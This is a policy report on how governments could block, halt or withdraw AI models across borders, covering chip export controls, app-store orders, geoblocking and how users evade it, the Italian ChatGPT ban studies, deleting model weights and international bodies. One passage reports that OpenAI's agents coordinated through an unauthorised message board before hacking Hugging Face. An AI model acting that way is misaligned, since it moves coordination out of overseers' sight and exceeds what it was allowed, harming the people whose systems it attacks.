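The United States can also put slower pressure on developers abroad by controlling exports of the most advanced AI chips. Its rules cover many chips made in other countries with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan. The rule on data centres that supply Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November 2026, uses these controls to reach developers who rent computing power in third countries.

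Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company wants to rent American chips to a developer in Shanghai. The developer is unlikely to obey an order from the United States, and American officials are not allowed to enter the data centre in Malaysia. But the United States can refuse the licence that the rule requires for the chips. The Malaysian company must then choose between one Chinese customer and its supply of American chips, and it will usually need the chips more.

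The rule does not shut down any particular model, since the developer can move its work to machines in China or use Chinese chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so a shortage would delay the developer's next model long before it stopped the current one. That may be enough for a government that wants to slow a foreign developer over several years, but it would do almost nothing to stop a model that was already attacking power stations.

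Chip controls also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A data-centre company has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and it may turn away a harmless Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent because checking the details is not worth the risk.

### Private companies as judges

Christakis objects that Berlin's approach could turn Apple and Google into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes. To answer the notice properly, Google's staff would have had to decide what counts as a data transfer, which Berlin's regulator and a specialist in the field disagree about. Another store might have decided the opposite, leaving the app available on one kind of phone but not another.

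A company in this position also has little incentive to get the law right. A store that wrongly removes a foreign chatbot loses a little commission and annoys some customers. If it wrongly keeps the chatbot, it may face no penalty, as in Berlin, or one larger than its annual revenue, as with TikTok. Whether it complies will therefore tend to depend on whether the regulator can punish it, rather than on whether the regulator has understood the law correctly.

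The best reply is to keep the legal decision with public authorities. Christakis's proposal, set out by the Cross-Border Data Forum, is that regulators should normally use the GDPR's own powers against the developer, and turn to a binding order against a platform only when the developer has no base in the EU and refuses to cooperate. The platform would then have to carry out a decision that a court could review, rather than make the decision itself. DeepSeek would probably meet both conditions, at least in its dealings with Berlin's regulator.

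A right of appeal helps little if only the platform can use it, because Google has no strong reason to spend money defending a competitor's chatbot. The developer needs to be able to appeal too. The developer's users may have a better case than either company, as Legion tried to show when it sued over the US order to Anthropic.

European law may be moving in the other direction. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* warns that people who present a complaint as a privacy matter can now credibly argue that a platform has no immunity and should remove a post without telling the author or allowing an appeal. The Russmedia ruling did not concern app stores, and courts may not extend it to them. If they did, Google would have much more reason to remove an app after a notice like Berlin's, even if it thought the regulator was wrong.

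In an emergency there may be no time for a court to rule first. Sobel's clause therefore let the minister's officials act at once, for instance by closing an operator's premises, if they believed the operator was breaking the regulations. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The clause gave no such right to the data centre's other customers, so a hospital that lost its records system along with the dangerous model would have had to find another way to bring its case.

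## How well does blocking a model in one country work?

Blocking an AI model in one country keeps out many casual users, but determined users can usually get through. A block can still be useful to a government, because a developer that wants its users back may agree to change its product. No one knows how many people a block on a chatbot stops. The most careful studies are of Italian programmers in 2023, when ChatGPT was far less capable than today's models and far fewer people relied on it.

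The developer is in the best position to run a block. When it refuses users in a particular country (geoblocking), it can check their accounts, payment details and past behaviour, and close an account months later if it finds that the user should have been refused. An internet provider that blocks a model against the developer's wishes sees only encrypted traffic and its destination. If a user sends the traffic through another server, the provider can't see the true destination either.

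### How a developer works out where its users are

To block users in one country, developers usually start by checking IP addresses. Registries assign these in batches to internet providers and other organisations, and several companies sell databases that match each batch to a place. The databases generally get the country right, but they show where the connection is, which may not be where the user is. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, so the developer sees the server's address and someone in Milan can appear to be in Zurich.

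A developer can block the IP addresses it knows VPN companies use, but this also blocks people in permitted countries who use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires one. VPN companies keep changing their addresses, and some services send traffic through ordinary home connections, which are much harder to spot. Developers can add other checks, but people have found ways around those too.

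| Check | What it shows | Usual way round it | Who may lose access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection seems to start | A VPN | Travellers, and VPN users in permitted countries |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | A rented foreign number | Migrants who kept their old number |
| Payment card | The country of the bank | A foreign card, or a free account | Residents who bank abroad |
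| Identity document | Name and nationality, sometimes an address | An account that someone else verified | People without a suitable document |
| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | A reseller, or an undisclosed parent company | Firms with complicated shareholdings |

The checks work better together. A customer with a French IP address, a Chinese phone number and a computer clock set to Beijing time is fairly easy to notice.

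### Claude users in China

Anthropic has more reason than most developers to make these checks work. It has never offered its Claude models in mainland China, and it accuses Chinese rivals of copying them. Its latest policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, it excludes people and businesses in unsupported places and foreign companies controlled from those places. Some users said that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified themselves with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. A passport is weak evidence because it shows nationality, and the policy depends on where people live.

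Many people in China use Claude even though Anthropic doesn't permit it there. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Anthropic's account bans, describes users who compare notes on which IP addresses, time zones and language settings are safe. Others buy ready-made accounts or pay a relay service. The relay's operator holds accounts in a permitted country, forwards customers' questions to Claude and sends back the answers, so Anthropic may see one busy customer abroad instead of hundreds of people in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account.

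Large companies have simpler ways around a block. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes reports that ByteDance and the payments company Ant Group reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of those services. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore opens an account, its IP address, phone number and payment card are genuine, so only an ownership check would reveal the Chinese parent.

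People in a blocked country can also reach a model through products that other firms build on it. A translation app may send its users' requests to Claude under the app maker's account, so Anthropic knows where the app maker is but not necessarily where the users are. To block a country completely, a developer would have to make every firm that builds on its model check where its users are.

According to 袁, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. One user in China had prepared for a ban based on location, but lost the account because Anthropic's system judged its owner to be under 18. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that customers it later found had broken its rules provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 calculates this as $1.65 billion to $2.31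 billion and believes users in China contributed a considerable part of it.

That belief is plausible, but the prospectus figure covers every kind of violation and leaves out customers Anthropic never caught. The figure does show how much business can get through a developer's checks before the developer notices.

User complaints suggest that a determined developer can make evasion harder. Черкесова reports in *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* that in October 2026 users in Russia and Hong Kong, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, complained that they had lost access even through VPNs. Jin (2026) notes in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* that the company had announced no change of policy. This evidence comes from complaints rather than measurements, and some of the people who lost their accounts may have found another way in.

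Anthropic chose to keep these users out, but a developer that resents a government's order has much less reason to try. It could block the country's IP addresses, continue serving everyone who connects through a VPN, and tell the regulator it had complied.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Researchers have studied Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT more closely than any other. OpenAI turned the service off for users in Italy at the end of March, after the privacy regulator's order, and restored it four weeks later. Because the cut-off was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours before and after it.

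Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in the activity of Italian users with changes among users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a ready-to-use version of a program) fell by about 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. There was no clear change in this group's total activity, or on any measure for Italians who listed no organisation.

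The 50 per cent fall is small in absolute terms because releases are rare. About 2.4 per cent of the users with an affiliation published one on an average day, and the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. It was also the only clear effect among eight comparisons for those two days (four measures for each of two groups). If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸).

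Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs of evasion. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was about 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people had found a VPN and stopped looking. Italian use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address, also rose, but only through "bridges", entry points that Tor doesn't list publicly. Bridge use was about 9 per cent higher over the week.

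A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this paper, with a study of more than 36,000 users that also covered Spain. The 50 per cent fall in releases isn't among its main results. Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks), but their overall output showed no clear change. Less experienced users did more without ChatGPT, and were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on GitHub in the first two business days of the block. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix.

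In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks and found that Italians' code output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, with the largest drop among users with the newest accounts.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
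| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied after the ban began | Five business days | Four business days | Eight weeks, four of them after the ban ended |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release | Whether a user produced anything that day | How many projects, code changes and proposals a user made each week |
| Overall result | Down about 50% for two days, for users with an affiliation | No clear change | Down 6.4% during the ban |
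| Less experienced users | Fall mainly among older accounts | Output up | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, since programming projects unfold over weeks and four days may be too short to see an effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also estimate a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week of the ban. The choice of countries and the way they matched Italians with similar users elsewhere may also matter. They counted how much people did, whereas the main results of the 2024 paper record only whether people did anything. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results with counts. The two teams also define beginners differently, one as the newest quarter of accounts and the other as roughly the newer half.

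The studies' results may also be more compatible than they seem. The 2024 estimate has a wide margin of error, from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent in the chance of producing something on a given day, so a modest loss of output would fit both sets of results.

Some Italians had other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe later, which is probably right. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others. They consider the two results similar and conclude that few people switched.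 The difference could well be due to chance, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages.

Their check for VPNs is weaker. They repeated the analysis for the first week alone, assuming few Italians would have had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But Google searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, the effect of losing it completely would have been larger than 6.4 per cent.

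These papers are hard to use to judge the block, mainly because they measure programmers' work and not their use of ChatGPT. A fall in output suggests that some people lost access. No change could mean that most people got round the block, or that ChatGPT had not been helping them much. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get daily figures on VPN use, but they point out that many organisations forbid VPNs on their devices. This might explain why their first paper found an effect only among users with an affiliation. If so, OpenAI's block worked best where employers also banned VPNs.

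### Three blocks on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced its ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

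Internet providers carried out the Philippine block, apparently by giving false answers when browsers looked up the site's address. Customers of the provider Globe who tried grok.com saw a warning that their connection was not private, with a security certificate for "forbiddenaccess.globe.com.ph", according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026). That would happen if Globe had sent them to its own page, because the browser was expecting a certificate for grok.com. Philippine providers had already used false address answers to block all sixteen sites that the measurement group OONI confirmed as blocked in the first half of 2022, according to its *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022).

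If a provider blocks a site by giving a false answer when a device looks up its address, a user can avoid the block by changing one setting so that the device uses a different lookup service. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported on 19 January 2026 that people in Indonesia and Malaysia were still reaching Grok through such changes and through VPNs. Providers can block more thoroughly by refusing traffic to the site's numerical addresses, or by cutting any connection that contains the site's name, which is usually sent unencrypted at the start. A VPN gets round both methods because the provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

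Grok is also built into X. BitPinas reported that Filipinos could still use it there, although the article also described a "Connection Issue" notice in X's mobile app. To block this access reliably, the government would have had to block X itself or persuade X to turn Grok off in the Philippines.

All three governments restored access after X or xAI promised safeguards. The Philippines did so on 21 January, five days after users lost the site. Its cybercrime agency said Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). An official there told reporters that the agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied.

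Malaysia blocked Grok for twelve days. Its regulator had judged X's earlier response insufficient and said the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place (Bernama, 2026). It lifted the restriction on 23 January, after a meeting at which it sought commitments from X (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok*, 2026).

Indonesia waited longest to restore access to Grok. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) says that it had done so by 26 January, but ANTARA News reports that the ministry itself announced the restoration on 1 February, 22 days after the block began. X had sent the ministry a letter setting out the measures it was taking. According to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, the ministry restored access conditionally and said that it would test the measures and could block Grok again.

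The blocks probably helped to win these promises, but other governments were pressing X too. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere in Europe had opened investigations, and by the day Filipinos lost access to grok.com, X had already announced limits on images of real people in revealing clothing. X might have made most of the changes without the blocks. Still, Malaysia's earlier warnings had not produced safeguards that its regulator would accept, and the country got them within two weeks of its block.

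X could also meet these demands without giving up Grok. A government that considers the model itself too dangerous cannot offer to restore access in return for a fix, so it has to rely on the block to stop people from using the model.

### Making a block harder to evade

Russia has targeted workarounds as well as websites. From 6 September 2026, people in 27 Russian regions complained that they could not use ChatGPT. In *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026), The Moscow Times interpreted this as the possible start of a state block. Antipov's *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no worldwide fault at the time. ChatGPT was already officially unavailable in Russia, so many of the people complaining had presumably been using a workaround.

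Russian officials drafted plans for an AI system that could block 95 per cent of VPNs. *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs* (Amir, 2026) reports that the plan no longer appears in the national roadmap, though the filter it would have relied on has separate funding. Even if the system had met its target, people could have moved to the VPNs that still worked.

Democracies would find it hard to go as far. Jones (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* that closing every workaround would take identity checks, network surveillance and control over people's devices on a scale that most liberal democracies would not accept. A government would also need to exempt companies whose staff use VPNs to work from home, and people evading the block could try to use that exemption.

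### Casual users and determined ones

A block is more likely to stop casual users than people with a strong reason to keep using the model. Suppose a model has a million users in a country, and 100 of them use it to break into company networks. A block might stop 90 per cent of the ordinary users, who can easily switch to another chatbot, but only 10 of the criminals, who have more at stake and know how to use a VPN. The total number of users would fall by about 90 per cent, even though 90 of the 100 criminals would still be using the model.

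With those invented numbers, a block would work well against fake sexual images, because casual users can make them and there would be far fewer victims if far fewer people did. It would be a poor defence against a small group of skilled attackers and would do nothing about attackers in other countries.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from people typing into a chatbot, and businesses increasingly use AI in other ways. An Italian bank might run an agent on a cloud server in Ireland and send a model thousands of requests a day through the developer's business interface. Those requests need not pass through an Italian internet provider, and they reach the developer from an Irish IP address, so both a network block and a simple location check would miss them. But the developer knows the bank's billing address, and a bank is much less likely than a student to break its contract by hiding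 its location. If the developer cooperated, fewer business customers than consumers might therefore get around a block, and the block might cause more disruption.

No known published study has tested how well blocking a model in one country works, or measured how far use of Grok fell in the three countries that blocked it. Governments could learn a lot by requiring developers that cooperate with a block to report daily use by country before, during and after it. A sudden rise in use from neighbouring countries would give a rough idea of how many people had switched to a VPN.

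## What can an order do once copies of the weights are abroad?

A government can usually have a foreign copy of a model's weights deleted if the developer still controls that copy. If an independent company abroad holds it, the government needs cooperation from the company or the authorities there. Once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, no order can remove every copy. Even if every copy were deleted, a comparable model may soon be available, because open-weight models have recently matched the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) within about two to seven months.

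### Copies the developer controls

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its weights on servers that its Australian subsidiary rents in Sydney. The US government would send its order to the parent company, whose engineers in California could probably erase the copy remotely. The government would have much less power over the subsidiary, which is an Australian company.

American prosecutors tried something similar in 2013, when they obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Nobody disputed that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the United States, but an appeals court sided with the company in 2016 because the statute did not reach abroad. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The act does not cover destroying data, so a deletion order would need another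 legal basis.

Copies that a cloud partner operates are slightly harder to delete, because the partner's staff have to do it. Amazon ended its customers' use of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 by revoking access, which does not require deleting the copies. A government that wanted the copies deleted would have to say so in the order and, if it could, address the order to the partner as well.

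China's draft export rules of October 2026 also treat a developer's own servers abroad as a smaller risk. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence to install a restricted model overseas in a lower-risk arrangement, such as on its own cloud, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

### Checking that a copy is gone

Officials normally check exports by tracking serial numbers and visiting the places where the goods are stored. The R Street Institute points out that they cannot do this with a model served from the cloud. They would have to rely on the developer's records, which should show each time someone copied the weights and to which machine. Storage bills could help reveal copies missing from those records, since someone has to pay for the space each copy uses.

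A developer that always stores its weights in encrypted form can also destroy the keys. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so an employee with access to a running machine might already have saved an unencrypted copy.

Inspectors could check whether a particular server still holds the weights by filling its storage. Suppose the server has ten terabytes of storage and the weights take up one. The inspectors disconnect it from the network, send it ten terabytes of random numbers and ask for them all back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a server that had secretly kept the weights would have room for only nine terabytes and would fail the test. The computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test of this kind in 2010 for small embedded devices. It works only if the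 inspectors know about all the server's storage, and it cannot detect copies kept elsewhere, such as on a separate drive.

Together, these checks could give a domestic regulator fairly good evidence about the developer's own copies, though probably not enough to satisfy a rival state.

### Copies that another company holds

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October 2026 that it had registered some of its models for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Suppose it licensed an unpublished model to a telecoms company in Brazil, which ran the model on its own servers. Beijing could order MiniMax to end the licence, but it could not order the Brazilian company to delete anything.

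MiniMax might be able to require deletion if the contract provided for it. Brazilian courts would be more willing to hear a contract claim than to enforce a Chinese government order. The telecoms company would reply that Beijing was behind the claim. A similar objection defeated Britain's *Spycatcher* claim in Australia, even though Britain relied on the author's duty of confidence. MiniMax would have a better chance than Britain did, because it would be enforcing its own contract. Brazil could still require the telecoms company to keep the model running if hospitals or emergency services depended on it.

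The contract could also give MiniMax the right to send auditors, who could use the same tests as a regulator. Without that right, or help from Brazilian officials, nobody outside the telecoms company could check what it had deleted. MiniMax's best leverage might be the threat of withholding its next model. If the company still refused to delete its copy, it would keep a working model but receive no further improvements, including any fix for the flaw that had worried Beijing.

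Each additional holder also makes a leak more likely. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly on 4chan. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. The US Commerce Department argued in its short-lived AI Diffusion Rule that sending advanced models anywhere abroad, even to allies, made countries of concern more likely to obtain them, according to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025).

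### DeepSeek without DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud catalogue on 29 January. Amazon offered it to cloud customers on 30 January, the same day Italy's data-protection authority issued its order against DeepSeek.

The Italian order did not apply to Microsoft or Amazon, and the regulator had little reason to extend it to them, because its concern was what DeepSeek did with people's data. Someone who uses R1 on Microsoft's servers sends no data to DeepSeek, and a company that runs R1 on its own machines doesn't send its data to anyone. For a privacy regulator, this is arguably a good result. But a government that feared the model's abilities would have achieved almost nothing with such an order, because R1 can do the same things on any server.

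An order would also have to cover altered copies. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. An order that named only R1 would arguably not have covered it.

If China ordered DeepSeek to withdraw R1, the company could close its app, erase its own copies and take down its download page. Other governments could order hosting companies in their territory to delete theirs, and the United States could try to make Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, remove the files. No government would have a complete list of the people who had already downloaded the weights. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down soon afterwards because they had skipped a safety test, but other people had already downloaded it and put it back online.

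Checking that copies have been deleted is futile in this case. Even if inspectors proved that a particular server did not hold the model, its owner could download it again the same day.

### Why export rules leave published material alone

American export law does not control most material once it is public. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology and software as published once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, explains that most open-source software therefore falls outside the regulations. The Commerce Department could not use the regulations to stop Microsoft from offering R1 to customers abroad.

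The Harvard Law Review connects the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s had shown how awkward it was to restrict that access. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The exemption is also practical, because a licence requirement cannot take back information that foreigners already have and mainly burdens people who obey the law.

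The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used section 734.7 against the June 2026 order, because its software was so widely available. The argument is weak for the weights, because Anthropic had never published them and selling access to a model's answers does not make them public.

The exemption doesn't cover some published encryption software or files that are ready for a machine to make a gun or its frame. The department could try to add dangerous AI weights to these exceptions. It could then punish Americans who exported the weights or posted them online, but it would face a First Amendment challenge, and copies already abroad would still work.

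China's draft would likewise leave out technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry says it aims to create good conditions for international exchange. Chinese developers have also gained users abroad with cheap, capable models, AsiaOne reports, so they could lose business under strict controls.

New releases would also need licences, but they qualify for automatic ones, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company applies. The controls would cover models that have at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or rank in the world's top ten. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed the registration that China requires in the meantime, according to a state-affiliated account that ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *DeepSeek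 and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Through registration, Beijing at least learns about models before they are published, which is when a government has to act if it wants to stop one.

### How much time a halt buys

People who lose access to one model can switch to another. If the replacement is open-weight, governments can't withdraw it the same way, so the lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long a halt could remain effective.

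*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

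Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months, based on Epoch's own index of hacking and related skills. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
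|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score of the best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity score of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use.

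The time a government gains from a halt is roughly the lag minus the time the model has already been public. If the lag is six months and the government acts four months after launch, it gains about two months. The US order to Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's launch, so it could have gained nearly the whole lag. But 145 days after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's figures. On 1 December, Amazon, whose researchers' findings had prompted the order, published the weights of a model at about Fable 5's level.

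Models with similar overall scores are not necessarily equally dangerous. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attack code before releasing it. But people who have the weights can try to train that ability back in, and other developers have been less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. Epoch AI found that its successor, GLM-5.3, could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

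A halt might gain more time than the formula suggests if rivals depend on the model. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers, which they could not do with a model that nobody could use. A halt might gain less time if another closed model is just as capable, as Anthropic's tests of the June jailbreak suggested. Even a few months could be valuable if software companies used them to repair the flaws that the model could find.

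### Hosts and hardware

The best reason to think an order could still work against a published model is that most people can't run the largest ones themselves. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take ten H200s just to hold the weights. A good gaming computer could hold about 2 per cent of them.

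Even developers can run short of hardware. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own machines. Businesses often prefer to pay such a host, and *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that they will increasingly use open models this way for repetitive work. Orders to the large cloud companies could therefore sharply cut ordinary use in the countries that issued them, and perhaps in other countries if the United States gave orders to its own cloud companies. The United States would need a power other than export control, because export controls exempt published material.

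No known public figures show how much of the use of open-weight models runs through commercial hosts, so nobody can say how sharply use would fall in a halt. Customers could also move to a host in a country that had not joined the halt. Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

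Scarce hardware limits a service with millions of users much more than it limits a gang with a few targets. The gang could rent ten chips by the hour from a host that does not check what its customers run. Each working attack would cost about $1,000, so the gang could afford to keep using the model long after the large cloud companies had deleted their copies.

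## Is there an international body that could order a shutdown, and what could take its place?

No international body can order a developer to withdraw an AI model. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it can give binding orders to states. But the United States and China can each veto those orders, and companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. For now, a worldwide halt would need either an order from the developer's home country or many governments acting separately at about the same time. Regulators of aircraft, banks and consumer products already coordinate without a world regulator, and some of their methods would suit AI better than others.

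### What the existing bodies can do

The UN has two bodies for AI, and neither can give orders. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can explain why a type of model is dangerous but cannot tell a government to stop it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss policy, after which its two chairs write a summary. The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies.

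The panel can still supply evidence. Its preliminary report of July 2026 estimated that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). In September the panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That account came about two months after the hack, which is quick for a UN body, but a government deciding whether to switch off a model would need an answer much sooner.

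The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's records. In September 2025, however, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A year after Kratsios's speech, Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The panel has no power to control AI, so American officials presumably object to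 what it might lead to.

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. These are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, and the network helps them agree on methods. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An institute can stop a model only if its own country's law allows it, and most institutes cannot require developers to let them test one. For example, Anthropic was free to decline a British safety test in September 2026.

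The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself whether to impose one. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot order a halt. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

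The G7 has no founding treaty and no legal powers. Its main text on AI is the Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023, which developers follow voluntarily. At the G7 summit in June 2026, members cut off by the US order to Anthropic could only ask for access.

Nine governments and nine companies went a little further on 9 November 2026 by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, developers promise to build in reliable ways of switching off the models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and the leaders of Britain, France, Canada and Japan. If the companies keep this promise, a halt will be easier to carry out. But the declaration gives nobody the power to order one, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

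### The Security Council's power and the veto

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can find that something threatens international peace. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and this duty overrides their other treaties.

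The Council has interpreted threats to peace broadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. It could plausibly say the same of a model that criminals were using to disable power grids. It could then require every state to switch off the copies on its territory.

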